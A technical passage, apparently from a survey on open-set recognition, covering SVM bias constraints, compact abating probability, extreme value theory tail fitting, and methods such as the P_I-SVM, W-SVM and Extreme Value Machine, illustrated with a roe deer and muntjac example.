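The constraints are those of the ordinary soft-margin SVM, and C sets the penalty for violating the margin. When λ is positive, a lower bias improves the objective. In the equivalent problem for the weights αᵢ, only one constraint changes. The total weight of the roe deer examples must exceed that of the other examples by λ, instead of equaling it. Standard SVM algorithms can solve the new problem with little change.

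No weight can exceed C, so λ can be at most C times the number of roe deer. At that limit, every roe deer has weight C and every other example has weight zero. The score is then a sum of identical bumps, one centred on each roe deer, plus the bias, and the foxes no longer influence its shape. Raising λ moves the machine from an ordinary SVM towards a density estimate for a single class.

Mendes Júnior and colleagues prove that for C ≥ 1 some λ below the limit makes the bias negative. They search for it over a grid, using a reduced training set, and discard any model whose bias is not negative. They have no proof that the chosen λ also gives a negative bias on the full training set. This matters little in practice, because the designer can check the bias of the trained model. If it is not negative, the designer must retrain with a larger λ, although this never happened in their experiments.

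A designer can also bound the accepted region after training. If a trained radial-kernel SVM has a positive bias b, the designer can accept inputs only when f(x) exceeds some τ greater than b. Far from the data f(x) tends to b, so the SVM rejects distant inputs. An earlier method, decision boundary carving, also shifts the SVM's boundary but chooses the shift by minimising the training error. Mendes Júnior and colleagues note that this method cannot ensure a bounded region, since minimising the training error does not force the threshold above b.

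The main experiment compared the Open-Set SVM with eight other classifiers on about twenty data sets. The classifiers were trained on 3, 6, 9 or 12 randomly chosen classes, the rest were treated as unknown, and each draw was repeated ten times. Every method was tuned with a search designed for open-set problems, which makes the comparison fairer than the one from 2013. The Open-Set SVM ranked first on most of the six performance measures, followed closely by two methods based on extreme value theory, the PI-SVM and the Extreme Value Machine.

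The PI-SVM scored well without guaranteeing a bounded region, which suggests that the guarantee contributed little to the scores. A benchmark tests boundedness only if some of its unknown inputs lie far from the training data, but most unknown classes in these data sets came from the same source as the known ones. For two of the image data sets, the networks that supplied the features had also trained on the classes later treated as unknown. The ImageNet experiments avoided this problem. Part of the paper's case for the Open-Set SVM is its simplicity, since it needs no separate calibration step after training.

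### Compact abating probability

The radial-kernel results follow from a more general principle, compact abating probability (CAP), which Scheirer, Jain and Boult introduced in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (2014). Under CAP, the score for membership of a class abates, or decreases, with distance from the known data. More precisely, let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest training example of the class. A score M is a CAP if some decreasing function g that tends to zero satisfies M(x) ≤ g(d(x)) for every x. The score may rise and fall locally as long as it does not exceed this bound.

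Suppose the system accepts x only if M(x) ≥ τ for some positive threshold τ. Because g tends to zero, g(D) < τ for some finite distance D. An accepted input satisfies τ ≤ M(x) ≤ g(d(x)), so it lies closer than D to some training example. The accepted region therefore fits inside finitely many balls of radius D. If open space begins at a distance r ≥ D, the open space risk is zero.

For example, let g(d) = exp(−d). A threshold of 0.05 excludes everything more than 3 units from the training data. If open space starts at 1 unit, the threshold has to rise to 0.37 to guarantee zero risk. A threshold of zero excludes nothing, because every non-negative score meets it.

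The one-class SVM with a radial kernel fits this definition, with g(d) = exp(−γd²) and τ = ρ. The same argument applies to a binary SVM with the same kernel once the bias is moved to the other side of the inequality. A linear SVM's score is not a CAP because it stays constant or grows in some directions.

Bendale and Boult extended the result to weighted sums of CAP scores with weights between 0 and 1. If a sum of n such terms reaches τ, at least one of the scores reaches τ/n. The input must then lie within that score's distance limit for a threshold of τ/n, so no accepted input lies beyond the largest of the n limits. Bendale and Boult note that the result also holds for the maximum of several scores and can be generalised to products. When all the scores are at most 1, a product can reach τ only if every factor does, so a single CAP factor is enough to bound the region. In the W-SVM, which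 combines calibrated SVM scores, a one-class SVM bounds the accepted region.

Normalising the scores can make the accepted region unbounded. Suppose the average roe deer lies at (2, 0), the average fox at (−2, 0), and each class has the score exp(−½d²), where d is the distance to its average. At (10, 0), the roe deer score is about 10⁻¹⁴, so any reasonable threshold rejects the input. Dividing this score by the sum of the two scores gives almost 1, because the fox score is far smaller. Bendale and Boult warn against this normalisation in nearest-class-mean classifiers, which assign an input to the class with the closest average.

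The Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm accepts an input only if, after a learned linear transformation, it lies within a fixed radius of a class average. In a test on ImageNet with 500 known and 500 unknown classes, its accuracy was almost 74% higher in relative terms than that of the ordinary nearest-class-mean classifier, but that baseline could not reject inputs and so got every unknown image wrong. A smaller experiment is more informative because it included a nearest-class-mean classifier that could reject inputs, using a threshold on the normalised probabilities. This classifier did about as badly as the one without rejection, and much worse than the Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm.

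*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) also claims bounded open space risk for OpenMax, a neural network method that builds on the CAP argument.

### Distance limits after a linear transformation

Many systems measure distance after transforming the features, and a limit on that distance may be much looser in the original space. If a linear transformation shrinks no distance by more than a factor of c, then a limit of D after the transformation corresponds to a limit of at most cD before it. A projection onto fewer dimensions shrinks some distances to zero, so no such c exists.

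The Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm uses such a projection, so it accepts a ball around each class average in the reduced space, which corresponds to an infinite cylinder in the original space. Bendale and Boult's theorem for projections avoids this infinite volume only by restricting open space to a finite ball.

The random forest method of Feng and colleagues bounds the accepted region, but the bound can be very loose along some features. A random forest combines many decision trees, and one can measure the similarity of two inputs by how often they reach the same final branch. Some branches cover unbounded regions, so an input arbitrarily far from the training data can have the same similarity to it as a nearby input. Citing Bendale and Boult's theorem, Feng and colleagues therefore use the forest to learn a scale factor for each feature and measure distances between the rescaled inputs.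 A feature with little influence on the forest can receive a factor near zero. If the factor is 0.01, a limit of 1 after rescaling permits a difference of 100 in that feature, which is a problem if an unknown class differs from the known classes mainly in that feature.

### The size and contents of a bounded region

None of these theorems determines how large the accepted region should be. Bendale and Boult had to choose their algorithm's radius from data, by treating some training classes as unknown and maximising the F-measure. The best radius was about 5,000 in the units of the transformed features. Changing it by 20% made little difference, but too small a radius sharply reduced the number of known images the system labelled correctly.

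A bounded region can also cover gaps in the training data. Suppose the roe deer photographs form two clusters, one for red summer coats and one for grey winter coats. If the distance limit is more than half the gap between the clusters, the balls around them overlap, so the limit does not exclude inputs between them. A muntjac whose features fall in the gap may then pass as a roe deer.

The sign of the bias is less informative when the features are bounded. Many networks scale their feature vectors to unit length, so no two are more than 2 units apart. With γ = 0.1, the radial kernel between any two such vectors is at least 0.67. The kernel terms never get close to zero, so a negative bias does not imply that the machine rejects even one input it could receive.

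An auditor can check whether a distance limit is tight enough to matter by comparing it with the distances between known classes. If the formula for the radial-kernel SVM gives a limit of 215 and most foxes lie within 10 units of a roe deer, the limit alone would not exclude those foxes. The SVM may still reject them because it trained on foxes as negative examples, but it had no negative examples of muntjac.

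## Fitting an extreme value distribution to a tail

A designer who wants a bounded accepted region still has to choose its size. One natural rule is to reject an input that lies farther from a known class than almost all of that class's own examples. Suppose the designer measures how far 1,000 photographs of roe deer lie from the average roe deer in feature space. By counting, the designer would estimate that 1% of roe deer photographs lie at or beyond the tenth-largest distance, but the estimate is zero for any distance beyond the largest. Extreme value theory (EVT) can extend the estimate past that point by fitting a curve to the largest distances.

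*The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* (Sagar et al., 2024) traces the theory to Leonard Tippett, who studied cotton thread at the British Cotton Industry Research Association. He noticed that the weakest fibre determined the strength of a thread. He and R. A. Fisher then derived three limiting distributions for the extremes of independent quantities.

### Block maxima and exceedances

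Let X₁, X₂, … be independent draws from one distribution, and let Mₙ be the largest of the first n. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the shape of Mₙ's distribution after rescaling. Suppose there are numbers aₙ > 0 and bₙ for which the distribution of (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ converges, as n grows, to a limit G that does not put all its probability on a single point. Then G has the form

G(z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

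wherever the square bracket is positive. This is the generalised extreme value distribution, with location μ, scale σ > 0 and shape ξ. The sign of ξ separates three families. A positive ξ gives the Fréchet family, which arises from tails that fall off as slowly as a power of x. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(z − μ)/σ)), the Gumbel distribution, which is the limit for normal and exponential data. A negative ξ gives the reversed Weibull family, which has a finite upper limit.

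To use this theorem, an analyst could divide the 1,000 distances into 20 blocks of 50 and fit G to the 20 block maxima. *Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory* (2023) points out the drawback that a block's maximum need not be an extreme value. The analyst discards the second-largest distance in each block, even though it may exceed the maximum of another block.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem avoids this waste by covering every value above a high threshold u. Under the same conditions, as u approaches the upper end of the distribution, the excess y = X − u of the values above u approximately follows

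H(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σᵤ)^(−1/ξ)

This is the generalised Pareto distribution (GPD). Its shape ξ is the same as in the limit for block maxima, and its scale σᵤ depends on the threshold. For ξ = 0 it becomes the exponential distribution, 1 − exp(−y/σᵤ). For negative ξ, no value can exceed u − σᵤ/ξ.

If k of the n observed values exceed u, the share of all values beyond some larger x is approximately

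P(X > x) ≈ (k/n) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σᵤ)^(−1/ξ)

The factor k/n is the probability of entering the tail at all, which counting estimates well. The rest comes from the fitted curve.

### Nearest distances and the Weibull distribution

The theorem for maxima also covers minima, because the smallest of several values is the largest of their negatives with the sign changed back. The mirror image of the reversed Weibull is the ordinary Weibull distribution. For a quantity D bounded below by zero,

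P(D > δ) = exp(−(δ/λ)^κ)

with scale λ and shape κ, where κ = −1/ξ.

A proof in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* (Vignotto and Engelke, 2018) shows why this form suits the distance from an input to its nearest training example. Suppose the known examples have a smooth, positive density around the input in a p-dimensional feature space. The probability that a random example falls within a small distance δ of the input is then roughly the density times the volume of a ball of radius δ, or cδ^p for some constant c. With n independent examples, the chance that all lie farther away is roughly (1 − cδ^p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−ncδ^p), the survival function of a Weibull distribution with κ = p.

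If 1,000 examples are spread evenly over a 10 by 10 square, for instance, c is π/100. An input well inside the square then has a 28% chance of having no example within 0.2 and a 6% chance of having none within 0.3. In a simulation with two features, Vignotto and Engelke estimated ξ from each test input's distances to the training set. The estimates were near the predicted −1/2 for known inputs and much closer to zero for inputs from a well-separated unknown class.

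The derivation depends on how the probability behaves near zero, because knowing that distances cannot be negative rules out the Fréchet family but not the Gumbel. For example, if P(D ≤ δ) = exp(1 − 1/δ) for δ between 0 and 1, D is bounded below by zero, but the probability vanishes so fast near zero that the rescaled minimum has a Gumbel limit. The true lower limit can also be above zero, as it is for the distance from a roe deer to the nearest fox if the two classes are well separated.

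The lower bound on distances also doesn't determine the shape of the upper tail, which can be any of the three. A designer needs that tail to know how far roe deer fall from their average.

### Predicting when a recogniser has failed

EVT came into open-set recognition from work on a different problem, predicting from a recogniser's scores whether its answer is correct (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2010, *Meta-Recognition*). A face recogniser, for example, compares a new photograph with a gallery of known people and returns the person with the highest similarity score. At most one person in the gallery is the right match, so each search gives at most one match score, which is too little data to model. The search also gives hundreds of non-match scores, which are enough to show how high such scores usually get.

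One procedure for predicting whether a recogniser has succeeded sorts its scores, sets the top one aside and fits a Weibull distribution to the next highest scores. If the top score is an outlier under the fitted distribution, the system predicts success; otherwise, it predicts failure. The fit excludes the top score because a score from a correct match would stretch the curve and so look less like an outlier.

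On 1,204 face comparisons, 935 of which the recogniser got right, the procedure had an equal error rate of about 10%, meaning that it wrongly predicted success for about 10% of the failures and failure for about 10% of the successes. A simple threshold on the top score had an equal error rate of 20%. The result is promising, but Scheirer and colleagues reported it for the tail size that worked best on this data set, 200 scores, which gives their method some advantage. They also report that a cut-off of 1 − 10⁻⁸ on the fitted distribution often worked well. Taken literally, this would mean one false prediction of success in a hundred million failures, but their largest test included only 508 failures, so the cut-off is better understood as a tuned setting than as an error rate.

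Their comparison gives little evidence about which distribution the scores follow. The Weibull and the reversed Weibull did about equally well, even though they are mirror images and only the reversed one is justified in theory for maxima bounded above. Both did better than the generalised extreme value distribution, which includes the reversed Weibull as a special case, possibly because its extra flexibility made the fit less stable.

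*Robust Fusion* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2010) used EVT to put scores from different recognisers on a common scale. Later open-set methods often fit the tail of each known class's training distances instead, and treat an input as suspicious when its distance lies too far out in that tail.

### Must score tails follow an extreme value law?

The recognition literature has often stated the theorems too strongly. According to *Meta-Recognition*, taking the top scores "always results in a EVT distribution", given enough samples and classes, and this distribution is Weibull if the scores are bounded. *The Extreme Value Machine* (Rudd, Jain and colleagues, 2015) makes the claim for all distances and similarity scores, whose tails "must always follow an EVT distribution". *Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices* (2021), which recognises radio transmitters, also chooses the Weibull, arguing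 that it suits bounded quantities.

The theorems prove only that if the rescaled maximum has a limit, the limit belongs to one of the three families. Some distributions have no such limit. Rudd and colleagues mention continuity and an inverse as examples of good behaviour, but these do not guarantee one. For example, the distribution with P(X > x) = 1/ln x for x above e has both, but its tail is so heavy that no choice of aₙ and bₙ gives such a limit. Feature distances are unlikely to behave this badly, so this gap matters less in practice than the other gaps.

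Mistakes about boundedness are more common. Rudd and colleagues derive a Weibull law for the distance from a training example to other classes by assuming that a limit exists and noting that distances are bounded below. But a lower bound alone does not imply a Weibull limit, as the Gumbel example shows.

Independence can also fail. When one photograph is scored against a whole gallery, every score depends on that photograph, so if it is blurred, many scores may change together. Scheirer and colleagues therefore relax independence to exchangeability, the assumption that the joint distribution of the data does not depend on their order. They acknowledge that this yields at most a mixture of extreme value distributions, and a mixture of Weibull distributions is generally not itself a Weibull. They recover the ordinary result by adding assumptions about how the scores arise. With a camera trap,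 the 20 largest distances may come from bursts of photographs of two odd-looking deer. Those distances would provide much less information about roe deer in general than 20 independent ones.

Even when a limit exists, a finite sample may be far from it. The normal distribution has a limiting shape parameter of zero, but a GPD matched to the mean and variance of its top 2% has a shape of about −0.1. Sagar and colleagues warn that EVT may be inaccurate for very small samples because its results are asymptotic.

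The cited theorem also does not match the fitted data. Scheirer and colleagues recognise that scores do not follow an extreme value law merely because they lie in the tail. To justify using one, they imagine the gallery divided into "portfolios", each with its own best score, and argue that the top scores overall are the best of these portfolio maxima. But the k largest values of a sample are not the maxima of k blocks. If 1,000 independent scores are divided at random into 20 blocks of 50, the probability that each block contains exactly one of the 20 highest scores is about 3 in 100 million. On average, only about 13 of the blocks contain any of them.

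The k largest values are exceedances over a threshold, so the second extreme value theorem applies and the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) is the appropriate one to fit. Vignotto and Engelke criticize the Extreme Value Machine on these grounds. Rudd and colleagues, who introduced the method, mention the second theorem in a footnote but base the method on the first.

### How to fit the tail and check the fit

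Some open-set methods use the GPD. *Sparse Representation-based Open Set Recognition* (2017) fits it to reconstruction errors, which measure how badly a combination of training examples reproduces an input. To get realistic errors, the method repeatedly splits the known examples and uses one part to reconstruct the other. Splitting the examples is also good practice when fitting distances, because a network usually places its training photographs closer to their class average than it places new ones.

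With the distances in hand, the designer sorts them and chooses the tail size k, the number of largest distances to fit. The threshold u can be the next distance down. A large k brings in ordinary values to which the limit theorem does not apply, and a small k leaves little to fit. *C2AE* (2019), an open-set method built on a network that learns to reconstruct its inputs, uses the mean excess function for this choice. This is the average amount by which the values above a threshold t exceed it. If the GPD holds above u and ξ is below 1, the mean excess is

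(σᵤ + ξ(t − u)) / (1 − ξ)

for every t above u. The designer can therefore plot the mean excess against t and look for the point beyond which the plot is roughly straight. Statisticians have also proposed automatic rules, some based on goodness-of-fit tests, and *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) takes up the question again. Many open-set researchers instead choose k by validation, looking for the value that gives the best recognition results.

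Maximum likelihood then finds the scale and shape under which the observed excesses y₁, …, yₖ are most probable. For the GPD, this means maximising

−k ln σᵤ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ ln(1 + ξyᵢ/σᵤ)

There is no general formula for the maximum, so software searches for it numerically. If the designer fixes ξ at zero, the best scale is the average excess.

The designer can check the fit with a quantile plot. The i-th smallest of the k excesses is plotted against the fitted distribution's quantile at probability (i − ½)/k. If the fit is good, the points lie close to the diagonal. A systematic bend at the upper end suggests that the fitted distribution will extrapolate badly.

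The plot should focus on the tail, because a good fit elsewhere can hide a bad one there. *Predicting wave heights for marine design by prioritizing extreme events in a global model* (2019) fitted a shifted Weibull distribution to wave heights and found that it described most of the data decently. Beyond the 99th percentile, the distribution underestimated the observed densities in every data set, so its predicted extreme waves were too low. An open-set recogniser that underestimated its tail in the same way would reject too many known inputs.

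### Three shapes that twenty distances cannot separate

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 roe deer distances exceed the threshold u = 5, the largest is 6.4, and the fitted scale is 0.5. A new photograph lies at 6.5, 1.5 beyond the threshold. If the shape is zero, the estimated share of roe deer distances that are at least 6.5 is 0.02 × exp(−1.5/0.5), or about 0.001. The table gives the estimates for two other shapes, with the scale unchanged.

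| Shape ξ | Share of roe deer beyond 6.5 | Share beyond 8 | Distance that 1 in 10,000 exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.00001 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 7.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.0024 | 0.0006 | 11.5 |

At 6.5, the estimates for shapes −0.3 and 0.3 differ by a factor of about 250. With the negative shape, no roe deer can lie beyond 6.67.

Twenty distances are not enough to choose between these shapes. When ξ > −½, the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ has a large-sample standard error of (1 + ξ)/√k. With k = 20 and ξ near zero, this is 0.22, so the 95% interval around an estimate of zero is about ±0.44. Narrowing it to ±0.1 would take about 380 exceedances. If these have to come from the top 2% of the data, the designer needs about 19,000 photographs of roe deer.

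The table overstates the problem somewhat, because in a real fit a higher shape tends to go with a lower scale. If the scale is adjusted so that all three curves have the same average excess of 0.5, the estimates at 6.5 range only from 0.0004 to 0.0013. But the distance that 1 roe deer in 10,000 exceeds still ranges from 6.7 to 9.6, and a designer would use EVT to estimate this kind of number.

A quantile plot helps little with only 20 exceedances. With the scale at 0.5, the three curves predict a median exceedance between 5.31 and 5.39. They differ clearly only in the largest exceedance, which they predict to be about 6.1, 6.8 and 8.4, and the sample has just one observation to compare with those predictions.

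The shape parameter ξ is much easier to estimate when we know where the distribution ends. When Vignotto and Engelke test whether an input could be known, they set the lower limit of its distances to zero, which leaves only ξ to estimate. The standard error is then |ξ|/√k. In ten dimensions, where ξ should be −0.1, it is 0.02 for k = 20, compared with 0.20 when the limit is unknown. (They give the variance of p times the estimate as 1, but the standard result is 1/k. This error does not affect their classifier, because they set its thresholds from the training data.) The designer does not know how far roe deer can lie from their average, so cannot fix the limit in this way.

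There is still a good case for fitting the tail, since no training example lies beyond 6.5 and counting therefore cannot distinguish a photograph at that distance from one at 8. If none of 1,000 independent examples lies beyond a distance fixed in advance, counting shows only that the true share beyond it is below about 0.003, with 95% confidence. Similarly, a conformal p-value, which ranks a new input among held-out known examples, cannot fall below 1/1,001 when there are 1,000 of them. A fitted GPD gives an estimate at any distance. With a shape of zero, it estimates that the share of known examples beyond 8 is one-twentieth of the share beyond 6.5.

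Whether a designer needs to fit an extreme value distribution depends on the false rejection rate they can tolerate. To reject about 1% of roe deer, they can set the threshold at the tenth-largest of the distances from 1,000 photographs. But if a network of cameras records 10,000 roe deer a day and its operators can tolerate only one false rejection a day, 1,000 photographs are too few to find the threshold by counting. EVT can estimate it, but most of the estimate's precision comes from an assumption about the shape of the tail.

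### What libMR computes

Many open-set methods fit a Weibull distribution to the k largest values instead of using the GPD or block maxima. Much of this practice goes back to libMR, a software library by members of the meta-recognition group. PyPI's *libMR* page lists FitHigh, a function for data in which larger values are better, and FitLow, for data in which smaller values are better. The library shifts and flips the data as needed and returns a "w-score" from the fitted curve. *Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices* applies FitHigh to the 20 largest distances of a class.

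A Weibull curve fitted to excesses over a threshold has the form 1 − exp(−(y/λ)^κ). It matches a GPD only when κ = 1, where both are exponential. For other values of κ, the two may look alike over the observed range but diverge beyond it. The Weibull cannot represent a tail that has a finite upper limit or one that decays as a power law. It may still describe 20 points adequately, but the limit theorems do not justify its use.

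The fitted value is also easy to misread because the Weibull curve describes only the examples in the tail. Suppose a new photograph lies at the same distance as the tenth-largest of the 1,000 roe deer distances. About half of the 20 fitted distances are smaller, so a curve that fits them well gives the photograph about 0.5. Only 1% of all the roe deer lie that far out, which the designer can calculate by multiplying the remaining 0.5 by k/n, giving 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. A reader could mistake the 0.5 for the probability that the photograph shows a roe deer, or for the share of all roe deer beyond that distance.

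Without this correction, the number depends heavily on the tail size. If the designer fits the 100 largest distances instead, about 90 of them are smaller than the new photograph's distance, and the curve gives the same photograph a value of about 0.9. A system that rejects inputs with high values will therefore tend to reject more when the tail is larger. Bendale and Boult saw this in OpenMax, which became better at rejecting unknown images as the tail grew but performed worse overall once the tail size exceeded 20.

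### Tail probability and the probability of being unknown

The corrected figure of 1% is the share of roe deer that lie at least this far from the average, not the probability that the photograph shows a roe deer. To find the probability that the animal is unknown, the designer would also need to know how common unknown animals are and how often they lie this far out.

Suppose a camera takes 100,000 photographs of roe deer, the known species, and muntjac, an unknown one. The threshold is the tenth-largest distance among the roe deer used for fitting, and 1% of the roe deer photographs and half of the muntjac photographs lie beyond it. If only 100 photographs show muntjac, 50 of them lie beyond the threshold, along with 999 of roe deer, so about 5% of the photographs beyond it show the unknown species. If half of the photographs show muntjac, 25,000 of them lie beyond the threshold, along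 with 500 of roe deer, and the share is 98%. The tail probability is 1% in both cases because the designer computed it from roe deer alone.

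## Calibrating SVM scores and distances between classes

Several open-set methods fit an extreme value distribution to the scores of a support vector machine or to the distances between known classes, instead of to the distance from a photograph to its class average. They then use the fitted curve to convert a new score or distance into a number between 0 and 1, which is called EVT calibration. This puts the classes on a common scale, but it doesn't necessarily bound the accepted region, and the meaning of the number depends on the data used to fit the curve.

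### The P_I-SVM

A one-class SVM trained on roe deer may separate them poorly from foxes, while a binary SVM may label inputs as roe deer in regions where it has no examples of any animal. *Multi-class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion* (Jain, Scheirer and Boult, 2014) combines the two approaches in the P_I-SVM, where P_I stands for the probability of inclusion in the class. The method scores inputs with a binary SVM and fits a Weibull distribution only to the roe deer scores.

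The method starts with a radial-kernel SVM for each known class against all the others. For roe deer, it computes the score of every roe deer training photograph and keeps the positive ones. It then selects the lowest of these, 1.5 times as many as there are roe deer among the support vectors (the training examples with non-zero weight). To these scores it fits a Weibull distribution with location a, scale λ and shape κ. A new input with a score s above a gets the value

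P_I = 1 − exp(−((s − a)/λ)^κ)

and an input with a lower score gets zero. The system repeats this for every class, picks the class with the highest value and rejects the input if that value is below a threshold δ.

Suppose a = 0, λ = 0.8 and κ = 2. A score of 0.2 then gives 0.06, a score of 0.8 gives 0.63, and a score of 1.6 gives 0.98. A threshold of δ = 0.07 rejects every score below about 0.22.

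P_I never falls as the score rises, so for a single class the calibration has the same effect as raising the SVM's own threshold from 0 to 0.22. It can't correct the order in which the SVM ranks inputs. With several classes, it adds a separate cut-off for each and a way to compare classes whose SVMs produce scores on different scales.

This also explains why the accepted region can be unbounded. Far from the training data, the score of a radial-kernel SVM approaches its bias b, so P_I approaches its value at b. In the example, a bias of 0.1 gives a P_I of 0.016 and the system rejects distant inputs, but a bias of 0.3 gives a P_I of 0.13 and the system accepts them in every direction. Mendes Júnior and colleagues warn of this unbounded acceptance, which can arise when the bias lies within the range of scores used for the fit. An auditor can check for it by computing P_I at the bias of each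 SVM.

Jain and colleagues call their estimate unnormalised because the values for different classes need not add up to 1. Normalising them would require a term for the unknown classes, which nobody can compute. They also multiply each value by the prior probability of its class and state that only the relative sizes of the priors matter, which is true for choosing between classes but not for rejection, because δ is a fixed threshold. With 15 equally likely classes and priors that add up to 1, no product can exceed 0.067, so the highest threshold in their letter experiment, 0.072, would have rejected every input. When the priors are equal, setting each of them to 1 avoids the problem.

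P_I describes only the lower tail of the scores. Suppose 1,000 roe deer training photographs have positive scores and the tail contains 400 of them. If the curve fits well, a threshold of 0.07 rejects about 7% of the tail, which is 28 photographs, or 2.8% of the 1,000. The false rejection rate on new photographs will probably be higher, because an SVM usually gives its training examples better scores than new ones.

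### The W-SVM

Scheirer, Jain and Boult proposed the W-SVM in the paper that introduced compact abating probability (CAP). It uses two SVMs per class, a one-class SVM and a binary SVM. The one-class SVM screens the input first, and the system rules out the class if that SVM's calibrated value is 0.001 or less. Otherwise, the system calculates two probabilities from the binary SVM's score.

The first is the probability of inclusion, from a Weibull distribution fitted to roe deer scores near the boundary. The second is the probability of exclusion, meaning that the input does not belong to the other known classes, from a reversed Weibull fitted to the scores of the other animals. According to Geng and colleagues, the system multiplies the two, picks the class with the highest product among those that passed the screen, and rejects the input if that product is below δ. If an input has an inclusion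 probability of 0.6 and an exclusion probability of 0.5, the product is 0.3, so the system accepts the input when δ is 0.07.

The second probability would not be enough on its own, because an animal that is clearly not a fox could be a muntjac rather than a roe deer. Jain and colleagues make this objection to an earlier EVT method, which would estimate the probability that a face is female as one minus the probability that it is male.

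Both probabilities rise with the same binary SVM score, so their product does too. The product is not the probability of two independent events, and for a single class, thresholding it is again equivalent to thresholding the raw score. Far from the data, both probabilities tend to constants, and their product is not guaranteed to be below δ.

The one-class screen therefore gives the W-SVM its CAP property. Mendes Júnior and colleagues likewise attribute the bound on the W-SVM's accepted region to the one-class model, not EVT. The region is bounded only if the calibrated one-class value falls below 0.001 far from the data. A designer can check this by computing the value for an input whose kernel terms are all zero. Since 0.001 is a lenient cut-off, the screen probably removes few inputs close to the known data, leaving the binary SVM to reject most of the unknown inputs there.

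The Vision and Security Technology Lab, which developed both methods, describes the W-SVM as generally more accurate than the P_I-SVM but says it needs more computation. The W-SVM also can't be fitted to classes with too few examples, so Mendes Júnior and colleagues had to drop classes with fewer than ten examples from a network intrusion data set. Geng and colleagues object that both methods apply the same threshold to every class, even though the classes may be distributed very differently. They point to a later method, the probabilistic open set SVM, which sets a separate threshold for each class.

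### The Extreme Value Machine

The Extreme Value Machine (EVM) of Rudd and colleagues uses distances directly, without an SVM. It takes labelled feature vectors from at least two known classes and fits a separate Weibull distribution for each training point.

For a roe deer photograph xᵢ, the EVM measures the distance to every photograph of another class and halves it, because a boundary midway between two points lies at half their distance. It keeps the smallest half-distances, as many as the chosen tail size, and fits a Weibull distribution to them with scale λᵢ and shape κᵢ. The probability that the boundary around xᵢ includes a new input x is

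Ψᵢ(x) = exp(−(‖x − xᵢ‖/λᵢ)^κᵢ)

Each class's value is the highest value among its points. The system picks the class with the highest value and rejects the input if that value is below δ. Rudd and colleagues also tried averaging the few highest values for each class, which raised accuracy by only 1 to 2%.

They base the formula on what they call the margin distribution theorem. The theorem states that the smallest half-distances from xᵢ follow a Weibull distribution if there are enough examples of other classes, drawn from well-defined distributions, and the half-distances have a continuous, non-degenerate limiting distribution. The proof applies the limit theorem for maxima to the negated distances and selects the reversed Weibull family because these distances cannot exceed zero, but that bound does not rule out the Gumbel family.

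Even where the conclusion holds, it applies only to the other known classes. Ψᵢ(x) estimates how often the boundary would lie beyond x if someone sampled new fox examples. It is not the probability that x shows a roe deer, and the theorem does not cover muntjac.

Suppose the nearest foxes lie about 10 units from a roe deer photograph and the fit gives λ = 5 and κ = 4. An input 4 units from the photograph gets exp(−0.8⁴) = 0.66. At 6 units the value is 0.13, and at 8 units it is 0.001. The point accepts every input within a distance of

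r = λ(ln(1/δ))^(1/κ)

which is 6.4 units for δ = 0.07.

Each Ψᵢ is a CAP score, so any positive δ bounds the accepted region. This does not depend on the limit theorem, because any curve that falls to zero with distance would give a bound. The Weibull fit determines only how large the bound is.

The bound applies to the distance that the EVM uses, which need not be Euclidean. Rudd and colleagues found that Euclidean distance performed poorly on features from a deep network, so they used cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Scaling a vector by a positive number doesn't change this angle, so if the EVM accepts one vector, it accepts every positive multiple of it. The accepted region is then unbounded in the original feature space.

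### Pruning and incremental updates

Storing a Weibull model for every training point makes the EVM slow and large. Rudd and colleagues therefore treat a point as redundant if it is covered by another point of its class, meaning that the other point's Weibull model gives it a value of at least 0.5. In the example with λ = 5 and κ = 4, a roe deer photograph covers every other roe deer photograph within 4.6 units. The EVM looks for the smallest set of points that covers the whole class, which is a set cover problem.

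Finding the exact minimum number of points can take too long, so the EVM repeatedly picks the point that covers the most others. For a class with N examples, this greedy method selects at most about 1 + ln N times the minimum, or about 8 times the minimum for 1,000 photographs. In an experiment with 50 ImageNet classes, the EVM kept 16,309 of 64,817 points. On a letter recognition task without unknown classes, keeping all the training points gave 96% accuracy, keeping 40% gave about the same, and keeping 10% gave 92%.

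Pruning can only shrink the accepted region, because it leaves fewer points to take the maximum over. But every training photograph still gets a score of at least 0.5 from some retained point of its class. If δ is below 0.5 and scores aren't averaged, the EVM therefore rejects none of its training photographs, even if it wrongly rejects some new ones.

The EVM can also learn new classes without retraining from scratch. It fits models for a new batch of photographs, using the batch and the points it has kept, and then prunes the affected classes again. Rudd and colleagues note that new classes can affect earlier models. If muntjac become a known class, for example, nearby roe deer models need refitting because their radii were set without muntjac.

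### When the gaps between known classes set the boundary

The EVM fits its Weibull distributions without using the distances between roe deer photographs. Suppose every fox photograph were twice as far from the roe deer photograph in the example. All the half-distances would double, so λ would rise from 5 to 10 and the accepted radius from 6.4 to 12.8. For a muntjac 10 units away, Ψ would rise from 0.0000001 to 0.37. The EVM would then accept the muntjac as a roe deer, although only the fox photographs had moved.

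Vignotto and Engelke consider the EVM's most important drawback to be that a known class far from all the others gets a large accepted region, even if its own examples lie close together. The EVM then tends to accept an unknown class that is closer to this class than the other known classes are. They also object that Rudd and colleagues offer no way to choose δ for a desired false rejection rate.

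The opposite error is also possible. If another known class lies very close to the roe deer, the half-distances may be about 0.5 and the accepted radius only slightly larger. If new roe deer photographs typically lie 2 units from the nearest training example, the model would then reject most of them as unknown.

Vignotto and Engelke go further and argue that known classes carry no information about unknown ones. This is too strong as a general claim. If 50 known species all lie about 10 units apart, it is reasonable to expect that a new species will usually lie several units from each of them. But this is an assumption about how species are spread through feature space, and the margin theorem does not justify it. The EVM's approach also has an advantage for rare classes. Because the fit for each point uses examples of other classes, a species with only five photographs can still get a usable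 radius.

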